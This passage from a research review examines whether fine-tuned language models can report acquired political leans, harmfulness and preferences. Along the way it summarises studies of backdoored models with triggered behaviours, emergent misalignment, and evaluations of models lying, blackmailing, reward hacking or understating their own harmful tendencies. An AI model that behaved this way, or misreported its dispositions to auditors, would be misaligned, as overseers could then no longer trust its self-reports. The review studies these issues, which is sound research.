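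If this is right, a political version needs a model that already represents left and right, and at least one does. *The Neutral Mask* describes a direction inside Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. The researchers found it by training a classifier on the model's activations as it read 190,491 tweets from members of Congress. A text's partisan score is

s = h · ω

where h is the model's list of activations and ω is the direction. This establishes that the model can tell partisan texts apart. It doesn't establish that fine-tuning on answers about taxation pushes the model along ω, or that the model consults ω when someone asks where it stands. When Zhang and colleagues froze the neurons common to all their political topics, most of the spillover between topics remained, so a single shared direction is unlikely to be the whole mechanism.

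Even for risk, there is a serious alternative to this account. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering vectors in several ways and measured their effect on behaviour and self-description in four open models. To test behaviour, they used two gambling tasks from psychology, in which each extra card or pump of a balloon raises both the reward and the chance of losing it. To test self-description, they had the models fill in two questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than the effects of random vectors.

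Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests but behaviour in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but barely changed self-descriptions. The two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles to each other. Combining them with opposite signs usually made a model report more caution while it took more risk, or the other way round.

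So in these models, different directions moved risky choices and the answer to "are you a risk-taker?". Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a link between the two that is weak in the original model. How closely the question resembles the task may also matter. Bozoukov and colleagues asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which is close to the lottery choices in their training data, while a personality questionnaire has little in common with a balloon task. "Where do you stand politically?" also has little in common with an answer about the best tax base.

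### What "domain-local" means

Bozoukov and colleagues also tested whether a single general self-awareness feature explained their results. They trained separate copies of one model on the risk and code tasks and compared the resulting vectors. They describe the cosine similarities as near zero, but the values range from −0.27 to 0.19, while two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.01 of zero. Low similarity is also weak evidence that the vectors differ in content, because Wang and colleagues found low similarity even between vectors trained for the same mathematical function from different random starting points.

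The transfer test, which applied vectors from one domain to questions from the other, is more informative. Risk vectors produced self-aware answers to the code questions 18–22% of the time, and code vectors produced them for the risk questions 10–11% of the time. On their own tasks, the same kinds of vector scored between 0.76 and 1.00. Each vector still worked in its own domain after the researchers removed whatever it shared with the other domain.

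They conclude that behavioural self-awareness is domain-specific. A simpler interpretation is that each vector carries particular content, such as riskiness or insecurity, so pushing a model towards risk would not lead it to call its code insecure. On either interpretation, training on lotteries does not switch on a general self-report feature that would also work for politics. A political lean would need its own link between behaviour and self-description, and a perfect score on lotteries does not show that this link exists.

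### Reporting numbers instead of words

"Risky" and "insecure" are single words for behaviours at the end of a scale. A political lean usually lies somewhere along one, so the closest precedent is an experiment in which models had to report quantities. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character always preferred the option with the higher total

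U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x is the option's normalised value on one attribute and each w is the character's weight for it. The models saw 50 choices per character and never saw a weight.

Because the weights were random, a model couldn't guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. After training, Plunkett and colleagues used each model's choices in new cases to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, given the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

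A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the real weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29). That is far better than guessing, but too imprecise for an auditor to rely on any single number. When the researchers also trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The extra training also improved reports of preferences that the models had before any fine-tuning, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71.

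Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on the choices might also have taught the models to report the matching weights as a side effect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports could come from stored self-knowledge rather than live monitoring. An auditor who only wants to detect drift could use either kind of report, as long as it is accurate.

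Accuracy depends heavily on the model and the stage of training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All learned to choose well, but only the largest learned to report the new weights, and it acted on them long before it could report them. After roughly 32,000 training choices, its decisions correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its decisions at only 0.25. By about 96,000 choices, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

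The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse than chance. Their reports correlated negatively with their choices, so they tended to describe preferences opposite to the ones they acted on. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this. If the same thing happened with politics, a small model that had moved right would describe itself to the auditor as left-leaning.

They also found that a model's ability to report a preference depends on where in the network training stores it. When they trained adapters on all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, it couldn't report its preference weights. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported them much better and still made good decisions. They suggest that the model's verbal processes can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same model on the same slanted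 data, but in different layers, and end up with two models that lean similarly, only one of which can report its lean.

Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering also helped. In the one training run where Atkinson and colleagues tried this, the early collapse in accuracy largely disappeared. Anyone testing a political self-label should probably run the test both with and without reasoning.

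### The argument for extending this to politics

One can argue from these results that a model should be able to report an acquired political lean, since models can name behaviours they learned only from examples, and a political lean is also learned from examples. Unless something prevents it, a model whose politics have shifted should therefore report the shift when asked.

It is doubtful that a model would freely report a political lean it learned in fine-tuning, because chatbots have stock denials of holding political opinions, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that what models say about themselves is largely generic. Even if a model does answer freely, expecting it to report the lean assumes that models can reliably name what they learned and that a political lean resembles the behaviours they can name.

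### Behaviours that models fail to name

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, shows that models do not reliably name behaviours they have learned. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes that used substitutes for garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The share of dishes for which the model avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal then asked the model to list the ingredients it would use, followed by any that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. It named an average of 0.48 of the five as ingredients it would avoid before fine-tuning, and 0.16 afterwards. A version trained by reinforcement learning to leave the ingredients out named 0.07.

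This is probably because the model had learned to avoid the words themselves. When asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, it mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 36% of dishes, compared with 93% before. To report its behaviour correctly, it would have had to write "butter", which training had discouraged everywhere. Adding 20 examples of correct self-descriptions to the training data didn't fix this.

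Training can therefore interfere with the words a model needs to describe itself. Here it suppressed those words, whereas GPT-4.1's tendency to use the word "right" after free-market training could exaggerate its political self-label.

Self-report is also weak for behaviours that appear only under certain conditions. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models with a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, agreed that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce this on Gemma with models that took risks only after a trigger. The models learned the behaviour almost perfectly but identified the backdoor less accurately than the original model did. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, take this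 as evidence that self-report is severely limited when a behaviour has a narrow trigger. A political lean that appeared only in answers about immigration would be somewhat like a backdoor triggered by that topic, though much less artificial.

A defensible claim is that some models can name some behaviours, more often when the model is large and the behaviour is unconditional. GPT-4.1 may well be large enough, but it's less clear whether its political training was long enough. It saw 200 economics answers four times each, whereas Qwen3 needed tens of thousands of choices. But Qwen3 had to learn 500 random weights, while GPT-4.1 had to learn only one slant from the economics data, so the comparison is weak evidence.

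### How a lean differs from a taste for risk

In the risk task, the model learns to take the risky option every time, so one word describes its behaviour completely. The political shifts are partial, since right-leaning economics training moved GPT-4.1 by only about a fifth of the scale on average. The model would have to notice a moderate change, and the published scores for "risky" and "insecure" don't measure whether a model can do that. The experiments on decision weights are more encouraging, since those weights covered the whole range from −100 to +100, including moderate values.

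Risk also has a natural neutral point. Someone indifferent to risk takes whichever option pays more on average, which can be calculated. Politics has no neutral point that can be calculated this way. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* points out that "bias" usually means a deviation from neutrality, while political scientists define ideology by the pattern of positions someone expresses. A model asked whether it leans right must first settle on a centre, which differs between Switzerland and Texas. A report of how the model has changed needs no centre, but none of the tasks described above required a comparison with the earlier model.

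The fine-tuned model may not classify its own slant as a slant. Graham and colleagues asked the model they had trained on classical-music tastes what it thought about transgender people, and its answer began, "What I think matters less than what is true". Presenting a position as plain fact implies, in a sense, that the position has no slant. However, the original GPT-4.1, which they used as a judge, placed thousands of answers on a left–right scale, so the concept was available to it before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model might now put the centre somewhere else, which would be easy to test by having it score the same answers.

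A political lean also covers many issues, and a model's positions on them needn't move together. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained models to like teams from either the American South or the coasts and expected each to adopt its region's politics. Both drifted from the original model's answers, but they behaved much like each other and moved in no clear partisan direction. Some of the drift may have been incoherence. No word describes their new positions, so failing to supply one wouldn't be evidence about the models' self-knowledge.

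Plunkett and colleagues' method suggests a way to test self-description when no single word describes a model's shift. Their prompt listed the five attributes and asked for a number for each, so the model didn't have to name the preferences it had learned, such as Macbeth's when choosing a flat. A political equivalent would ask the model to place itself on issues such as policing, taxation and healthcare. The prompt would reveal which issues matter but not which way the model had moved on them. This would suit the sports models, or the music model that moved right on relationships and left on the environment, better than the economics models, whose shifts were all in the same direction.

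Researchers could also test the steering-vector account directly on politics, because Graham and colleagues produced a free-market lean in Gemma 3, the same model family in which Wang and colleagues found the vector for caution. If the adapter trained on economics adds nearly the same vector to every text, and that vector favours words like "conservative", then the lean is similar enough to a taste for risk for the account to apply. If the adapter adds different vectors to texts about policing and texts about tax, the model may have no single lean to describe.

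## What models say of their own politics and morals after fine-tuning

No published study appears to have shifted a model's politics by fine-tuning, asked the model many times where it stands, and compared its answers with the measured shift. Researchers who fine-tune models on political material usually measure the result without asking the model to describe itself. For example, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, then measured its lean by how often it adopted the positions of left-wing and right-wing users. The closest thing to a direct test is the pair of self-descriptions that Agiza and colleagues quoted from their openly partisan models.

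Even before fine-tuning, it is unclear how models represent their own politics. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass to eight Gemma and Qwen models, either with no assigned character or with instructions to answer as one of five political types. When told to answer as centrists, the models gave much the same answers as with no assigned character. Debevc and colleagues infer that the models in effect "perceive" their default stance as centrist, although most lean towards the test's libertarian left.

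That inference is shaky. An instruction to be a centrist may have little effect on a model that already hedges. Random answering also scores close to the centre on this test, and the researchers suspect their smallest models were doing something similar. Still, the method might be worth trying on a fine-tuned model, because the model can't avoid the question by disclaiming political views. Suppose a model trained on free-market economics gave the same right-leaning answers with and without the centrist instruction. Either its idea of the centre has moved with its answers, or the training has made it ignore the instruction. Its responses to the other four characters would help show which explanation is right.

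Some researchers have also studied the opposite direction. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on statements about what the models are, and this changed the preferences they stated about being modified or copied.

Most of the evidence on whether changing a model's behaviour also changes how it describes itself comes from two experiments. In one, researchers asked fine-tuned models about their own harmfulness and moral values, but not about their politics. In the other, researchers asked models about politics after training them only on sports teams.

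### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Vaugrante and colleagues worked with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful well beyond their subject. They fine-tuned two copies of each of three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano), one on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and the other on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then retrained all six models on the same questions with correct answers, or the same kind of tasks with secure code. With the three originals, they had 15 models. None of the training data asked a model to assess itself.

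The harmfulness test used 320 prompts that invite content such as insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and only its most harmful reply to each prompt counted.

They measured self-description in four ways:

- The model chooses one of two words, such as "harmless" or "harmful".
- It places itself on a scale from 0 to 10.
- It rates from 1 to 5 how well a statement describes it, such as "I regard myself as harmless rather than harmful".
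- It follows a rule that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, or the reverse, so the language of its reply gives the answer.

The researchers gave each model 500 prompts in each of four formats and averaged the results across formats. The trivia models looked most harmful when they had to choose between two words and least harmful when they gave a number.

In the table, both measures run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

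| Model and training | Measured harm: original | After bad data | After retraining | Self-rated harm: original | After bad data | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Nano, trivia | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Full, code | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
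| Mini, code | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Nano, code | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

After training on bad data, all six models became more harmful and rated themselves as more harmful. The size of the change also matches well for the trivia models, whose tracking ratios (change in self-rated harm divided by change in measured harm) run from about 0.9 to 1.1. These ratios are rough because the two scales don't share a unit. The code models are much less consistent, with ratios of 1.7 for the full model, 0.5 for mini and 1.5 for nano. Dividing their average change in self-rated harm by their average change in measured harm gives about 1.1, which obscures these differences. The mini model was the most harmful of the three code models but rated itself the least harmful.

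Much of the rank correlation of 0.79 between measured and self-rated harm comes from the extremes. The three original models are nearly harmless and rate themselves that way, while the three models trained on wrong trivia are the most harmful and give themselves some of the highest ratings. Across the other nine models, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.2. Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but they may be the closer comparison for the political shifts that follow from innocuous data. Their harm is low to middling, and those shifts are also middling, at about a fifth of the scale.

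### After retraining

The retraining step tests whether self-rated harm falls only as far as measured harm. In the trivia models it fell much further. Average measured harm fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while average self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have concluded that retraining had mostly fixed the models, even though they still gave harmful replies to many prompts.

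The gap comes mainly from the two smaller models. The full model mostly recovered, with its harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18 and its self-rating returning to zero. Mini's harmfulness fell only from 0.60 to 0.52, while its self-rating more than halved. Among the code models, mini's self-rating rose slightly as its harmfulness dropped.

Part of the gap may be an artefact of scoring only the worst of ten replies. A model that replies harmfully one time in ten has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), so it would get a high harm score even though most of its replies are harmless. If such a model called itself mostly harmless, it would be describing its typical reply fairly. Vaugrante and colleagues don't report the average reply, so the size of this effect is unknown. Even a large effect would offer limited reassurance, since developers usually care about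 the worst replies.

### Wrong answers about trivia, wrong answers about oneself

A model trained on 800 wrong trivia answers may have learned, among other things, to answer questions wrongly. The original full model described itself as harmless almost every time, so the "wrong" answer to "Do you consider yourself harmless or harmful?" is "harmful". The fine-tuned model could give that answer without any information about its own behaviour.

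Another test fits this explanation. The researchers gave the models hypothetical scenarios with one good and one bad option, such as telling the truth or misleading someone. After the trivia training, the full model chose the bad option 97% of the time. The full code model, which was also clearly harmful, chose it 13% of the time. After retraining on correct answers, the trivia model's figure dropped to 1%. These scenarios have an obvious right answer, so a model with a habit of picking the wrong one would tend to choose the bad option.

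The same habit could explain the gap after retraining. Retraining on correct trivia answers might quickly restore correct answers to other short questions, including questions about the model itself, but have less effect on the smaller models' free replies.

A tendency to answer wrongly can't fully explain the self-ratings, because the code data contained no wrong answers to questions and the code models' self-rated harm still rose to 0.36 on average. The code models are therefore better evidence about self-description, though their results are messier. Asking the trivia models the same questions about AI assistants in general would be a simple and helpful control. A model that merely answers wrongly should rate other assistants as harmful too, while a model that is describing itself would not be expected to. Vaugrante and colleagues report no such control.

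### How much of this is political

None of the self-assessment questions mentioned left or right, but one category of the prompts used to test behaviour asked for opinions on social issues. The published replies include a recommendation from the full trivia model to close borders completely to immigrants, and a statement from the full code model that same-sex marriage is immoral. In the judge's instructions, a sample reply claiming that feminism undermines traditional family structures is scored four out of five for harm. So some of what the study measures as harm would count as a move to the right in a political study.

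This doesn't make the self-ratings political. The original models almost never accept the word "harmful", so even a small change stands out. Someone can also hold a view, such as wanting closed borders, without thinking that holding it is harmful. "Conservative" isn't an accusation, and many people willingly apply it to themselves. A model might accept it more readily than "harmful", but the original model would probably respond with a disclaimer instead of a firm "no".

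The experiment would be easy to adapt, because Graham and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, GPT-4.1, on economics. A researcher could test their models with the four formats, using "conservative" and "progressive" in place of "harmful" and "harmless". The language format seems especially useful for politics, because a reply in French leaves the model little room to say that it is an AI without opinions.

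### Two versions of a moral profile

The moral part of the study bears more directly on stance. Vaugrante and colleagues gave all 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, which covers six foundations: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. They then built a second profile from the models' self-assessments, using the same four formats as before. They defined both ends of each foundation in the prompts, such as care and harm, and had the model indicate which end applied to it.

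Both profiles use a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Scores near −0.5 are close to the side that the original models favoured when they assessed themselves, scores near 0.5 are close to the opposite side, and 0 means no preference. For the trivia models, the averages were:

| Measure | Original | After wrong trivia | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Self-assessment | −0.32 | 0.04 | −0.23 |

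The two measures rise and fall together, and the tracking ratio for the first step is about 1.4. Judged by these averages, the models described the change in their morals fairly well, with some exaggeration. The results for individual foundations look very different from the averages. The next table shows how far each measure moved from the original models to the models trained on bad data, averaged over the three model sizes. Positive numbers are moves away from the side the original models claimed to be on.

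| Foundation | Trivia: questionnaire | Trivia: self-assessment | Code: questionnaire | Code: self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.58 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.33 |
| Proportionality | +0.51 | +0.34 | +0.03 | +0.31 |
| Loyalty | +0.32 | +0.50 | −0.11 | +0.33 |
| Authority | +0.42 | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Equality | −0.12 | +0.47 | −0.40 | +0.33 |
| Purity | −0.13 | +0.42 | −0.28 | +0.35 |
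| Average | +0.26 | +0.36 | −0.12 | +0.29 |

For the trivia models, the self-assessments and questionnaire answers agree on care, proportionality and loyalty. On equality and purity, the self-assessments flipped to the opposite side while the questionnaire answers moved slightly the other way. On authority, the questionnaire answers flipped and the self-assessments hardly changed. An auditor who used the self-assessments to find out which values had shifted would have been misled on half of the foundations, even though one self-assessment format is worded almost like the questionnaire.

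Vaugrante and colleagues blame ambiguous items in the questionnaire. That is plausible, because the original models were already inconsistent on these foundations. Their self-assessments were firmly on the side of equality (−0.38), but their questionnaire answers leaned slightly the other way (0.09). Purity shows the same pattern. On authority, the original models' self-assessments were almost neutral (−0.03), so there was hardly a position to reverse.

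The habit of answering wrongly would produce the same mismatch. In the full-size trivia model, the average score changed sign on all six foundations in both the questionnaire and the self-assessment, as it would if the model reversed every old answer. Wherever the original model's two profiles disagreed, the reversed profiles would also disagree, in the opposite direction. If this is what happened, the model had no coherent moral outlook to describe, so the mismatch isn't a case of a model acquiring a new outlook and describing it badly.

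Scores close to zero are ambiguous too. The trivia models' self-assessments averaged 0.04, about what random answering would give. The full-size model averaged 0.17, further from random, but mini and nano were both within 0.04 of zero. For those two, it would be safer to say that the original moral self-description disappeared than that it inverted.

The code models show the clearest divergence between questionnaire scores and self-assessments, but it's hard to say that their self-descriptions failed to track a moral stance, because the questionnaire may not have measured one. Their questionnaire average moved from −0.17 to −0.29, further towards the original side, while their self-assessments moved from −0.32 to −0.03. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the models became slightly more conventional in their morals but described themselves as having lost them. However, the full-size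 code model scored between −0.29 and −0.47 on every foundation, including equality and purity, where the original had leaned the other way. A model that agreed with nearly every statement, regardless of the value expressed, would get scores like these. Vaugrante and colleagues also mention that code models often gave random or inappropriate output, such as code instructions.

### Party support after training on sports teams

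The other experiment produced the closest result to a political self-label from models fine-tuned on data that never mention politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry made the Southern and coastal models described earlier by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples each. Each example paired a question about the model's favourite sports team with a team's name.

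Terry then asked the model for nine ratings from 0 to 9, using questions fixed in advance. Six covered its support for gay marriage, abortion, gun rights under the Second Amendment, immigration, spending on social welfare, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. One covered how serious a problem climate change is, and the last two covered the model's support for the Democratic and Republican parties. In the party ratings, the model states its political side without reference to any particular issue, though supporting a party isn't quite the same as placing oneself on a scale.

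Terry read the probabilities that each model gave to its five most likely replies instead of sampling many answers. On eight of the nine questions, the original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single digit. The fine-tuned models spread theirs much more widely. The original was almost certain to rate its support for gay marriage at 9, but both fine-tuned models occasionally gave it a 1. They also often gave ICE a 0, compared with the original's 5.

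The drift had no clear partisan direction. Both models supported gun rights, usually a conservative position, and abortion rights, usually a liberal one, more strongly than the original did. The party ratings were also inconsistent. Terry picked out some unusual answers for follow-up, including ratings of 0 for each of the two parties. The Southern model's unusual answers also included a 7 for the Democrats, so its rating of that party could change from rejection to support between attempts. A tracking ratio would be meaningless here because neither the stance nor the self-label was consistent.

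More varied answers can also look like a change of opinion. Suppose a model that always answered 9 now picks a random digit 30% of the time and answers 9 the rest of the time. Its average falls to 7.65, though its opinion hasn't changed. When the original model's answers were at one end of the scale, random variation can only move the average towards the middle. Random variation can't easily explain the answers of 0 for ICE, because the original model's answers were already in the middle.

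### Asking the models to explain themselves

Terry followed up by asking the models to account for their most unusual ratings. For each rating, the conversation began with that number already filled in as the model's reply, and a new message asked the model to elaborate on why it had chosen it. The original Qwen model then sorted 50 such elaborations per rating into five categories:

- *Justification*: a coherent defence of the number. After a 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model explained that the rating showed it did not support gay marriage.
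- *Reversal*: the model takes the number back. After the same rating, it also replied, "My response should have been a 9".
- *Contradiction*: the explanation fits a different number. Again after a 1, the Southern model called marriage equality a basic human right.
- *Non-answer*: the reply is on the topic but explains nothing. Asked about a 0 for the Democratic Party, the Southern model wrote only "Pragmatic Republicans".
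- *Incoherence*: the reply is nonsense or off the topic. The coastal model explained a 9 for abortion with a sentence about anxiety and taco ingredients.

The coastal model was more often incoherent than the Southern one. It was also less likely to justify its ratings, even in coherent replies.

The researcher supplied the number, often one that the model itself would seldom have chosen, so the reversals and contradictions don't show a failure of self-knowledge. If a model usually rates gay marriage at 9 and very rarely at 1, then "my response should have been a 9" describes its usual stance correctly. To tell accurate corrections from inaccurate ones, one would have to compare the reversals with how likely the model was to choose each number itself.

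The fine-tuned models had similar trouble justifying ordinary answers. Terry repeated the exercise with three ratings the original model typically gave, such as 5 for the Republican Party. The original model almost always justified them, while the fine-tuned models' responses fell into the five categories in roughly the same proportions as before. So their difficulty wasn't specific to the views that had changed. Training on one-line answers consisting of a team's name may have made them worse at explaining anything.

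### Losing the disclaimer

Terry offers several explanations for the drift. One is that the models had lost some of their ability to produce consistent ideas, so the wider range of ratings is mostly noise. Another is that something about sports had an effect. The most relevant to self-description is that the models had learned to express opinions at all. The original model tends to preface its justifications with a statement that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions or feelings. Every training example pairs a question about a personal preference with a definite answer, so the data contradict that statement a hundred times without mentioning politics.

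If that is right, fine-tuning first changed how the models described themselves, from having no opinions to having them, and their political answers changed as a result. An auditor would expect the measured stance to change first. A change in self-description would also explain why the Southern and coastal models behaved so much alike, because both datasets teach the habit of having favourites equally well.

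Terry didn't test this explanation, but it could be tested with a third dataset that trains a model to name a favourite colour or soup. The model would learn to express preferences without learning anything about sports or regions. If its ratings of the two parties spread out in the same way, training on teams wasn't necessary to produce the effect.

If a model dropped the disclaimer after fine-tuning, an auditor could tell that it had learned to speak for itself, but not whether it had moved to the left or the right. A model may also keep the disclaimer where its lean is strongest. The free-market answers that Graham and colleagues used in training are written in an impersonal academic style, without "I", so they give a model little practice in claiming opinions. A model trained on these answers could write right-leaning answers about crime and still give the usual disclaimer when asked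 about its politics.

### Taking on a character

A model may also describe itself differently because training has given it a different character. The best-known example is in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. According to Terry's summary, they trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, and the model then acted in general as though it came from the 19th century. Graham and colleagues suspect that their political results have a similar cause, with the model inferring an identity from the economics answers and applying it elsewhere. They leave testing whether a single identity is responsible to future work.

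If they are right, the fine-tuned model would describe itself as that character would, which needn't match how an outside observer would classify its answers. A model that had taken on the character of a partisan columnist would probably state its politics openly. One that had become an academic economist might say that it just follows the evidence, even as its answers on policing and the environment moved steadily to the right. Two models with the same measured lean could then give opposite answers to the auditor's question, depending on the tone of their fine-tuning data. The existing datasets allow a test of this, because Graham and colleagues wrote the same economics answers in both an academic and a chatbot style.

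## Whether a matching report shows self-knowledge

Suppose the model trained on free-market economics gives more right-leaning answers about crime and health, and also starts to call itself right-leaning. The self-label matches the measured stance, so an auditor who asked for it would learn something true. But the match alone doesn't show that the model has any information about itself. At least four explanations fit, and they make different predictions about what else the model will say.

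### Four explanations for a match

The model might have access to its own dispositions, so that its self-label depends on how it tends to answer. It could work out what it would write about prisons and taxes, then label the result. The label should then be accurate in detail. A model that moved twice as far should report a larger move, and one that moved right on policing and left on the environment should describe both shifts. If later training undid the shift, the label should revert. The model should also predict its own answers better than another model could with the same information.

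Alternatively, a single internal change might shift both the model's political answers and its description of itself. This is the steering-vector account applied to politics, and it doesn't require the model to have any information about its own answers. But the change would probably also affect how the model describes other things, so it might rate a typical voter or a neutral news article as more conservative than before. Removing the change from the weights should reverse both the stance and the self-description.

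The model may also have taken on a character, as Graham and colleagues suspect of their economics models, and may be labelling itself as that character would. If so, it should also answer unrelated questions in character, such as questions about its job or favourite books, and it might claim to have voted. A system prompt that gives it a different character should change the label. If the character would describe its own views wrongly, the model would make the same mistake.

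A matching report may be only a guess. If the question is "Has training moved you to the left or to the right?", a random answer will be correct half the time. Training data also contains a good deal of text about chatbots leaning left, so a left-trained model that repeats this common claim will be correct by luck. An accurate "right" is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than an accurate "left". A guess based on general knowledge should be the same before and after fine-tuning, and the same whether the question is about this model or about AI assistants in general.

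These explanations can overlap. For example, a single internal change could install the character. Guessing is the easiest to test separately and has had the most thorough test.

### Asking about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Seven covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, giving in to a user who disagrees, choosing wrong answers that earn points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail when a model's goals are threatened. The other two put the model in the role of an airline agent whose customer demands something company policy forbids. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve model entries.

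Each evaluation has several conditions. In the disagreement evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer after the user objects. The model predicted its rate for each subject, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero because it hadn't distinguished between them.

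They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" as the generic-subject control. If a model's answers contain information about that model in particular, changing the subject should make them less accurate.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
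| The model on itself, shown its results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model (Claude Sonnet 4), shown the same results | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact test items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

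Plain self-report was almost useless for predicting a model's behaviour. Showing the model the exact items helped, but questions about AI agents in general worked just as well (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error). Other models' answers about themselves predicted the behaviour better still, probably in part because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison tests whether each model's answers fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

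Larger models didn't give noticeably better self-reports. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were better than the smaller models' by 0.02, well within the margin of error.

The generic question still described the situation to the model as "you", so the model might have imagined itself and reported that. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person, and the correlations for the self and generic questions then differed by only 0.01. They also found that the difference between a model's two answers did not point towards the ways in which it behaved unlike other models.

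Asking a model about itself changed the level of its answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower on average than the rate for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.09 when they could see the exact items. Models tend to answer "Would you?" with a policy, such as "I would not", and the generic question with an estimate. The effect grew when a question made the behaviour sound worse. One Gemini model's average prediction for itself fell from 0.75 to zero once the description said that the model would be picking a wrong answer for points.

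Something similar may well happen with politics. "Has training made you biased?" invites a denial, unlike "Where do you stand on taxation?" If models favour neutrality as the more acceptable answer, they will label themselves too close to the centre, and the tracking ratio will be too low.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried a technique that surveys use for embarrassing questions. The model is shown a list of behaviours and gives only the number it would engage in, so its answer doesn't reveal which ones. The resulting predictions had zero correlation with behaviour. The models therefore probably weren't just concealing what they knew, though the researchers say they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

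### How much there was to know

A model can only show self-knowledge where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of its behaviour is its own with

individual share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For exam accuracy the share is only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard. Failing to beat the generic control there means very little.

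The airline tests are much more informative, because the share there reaches about 0.97. When the exact items were shown, self-predictions had higher correlations than generic ones, both for breaking policy (0.11 versus −0.09) and for handing the customer over to a human (0.22 versus 0.02). That could be a trace of self-knowledge, but each correlation rests on only seven conditions per model, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21).

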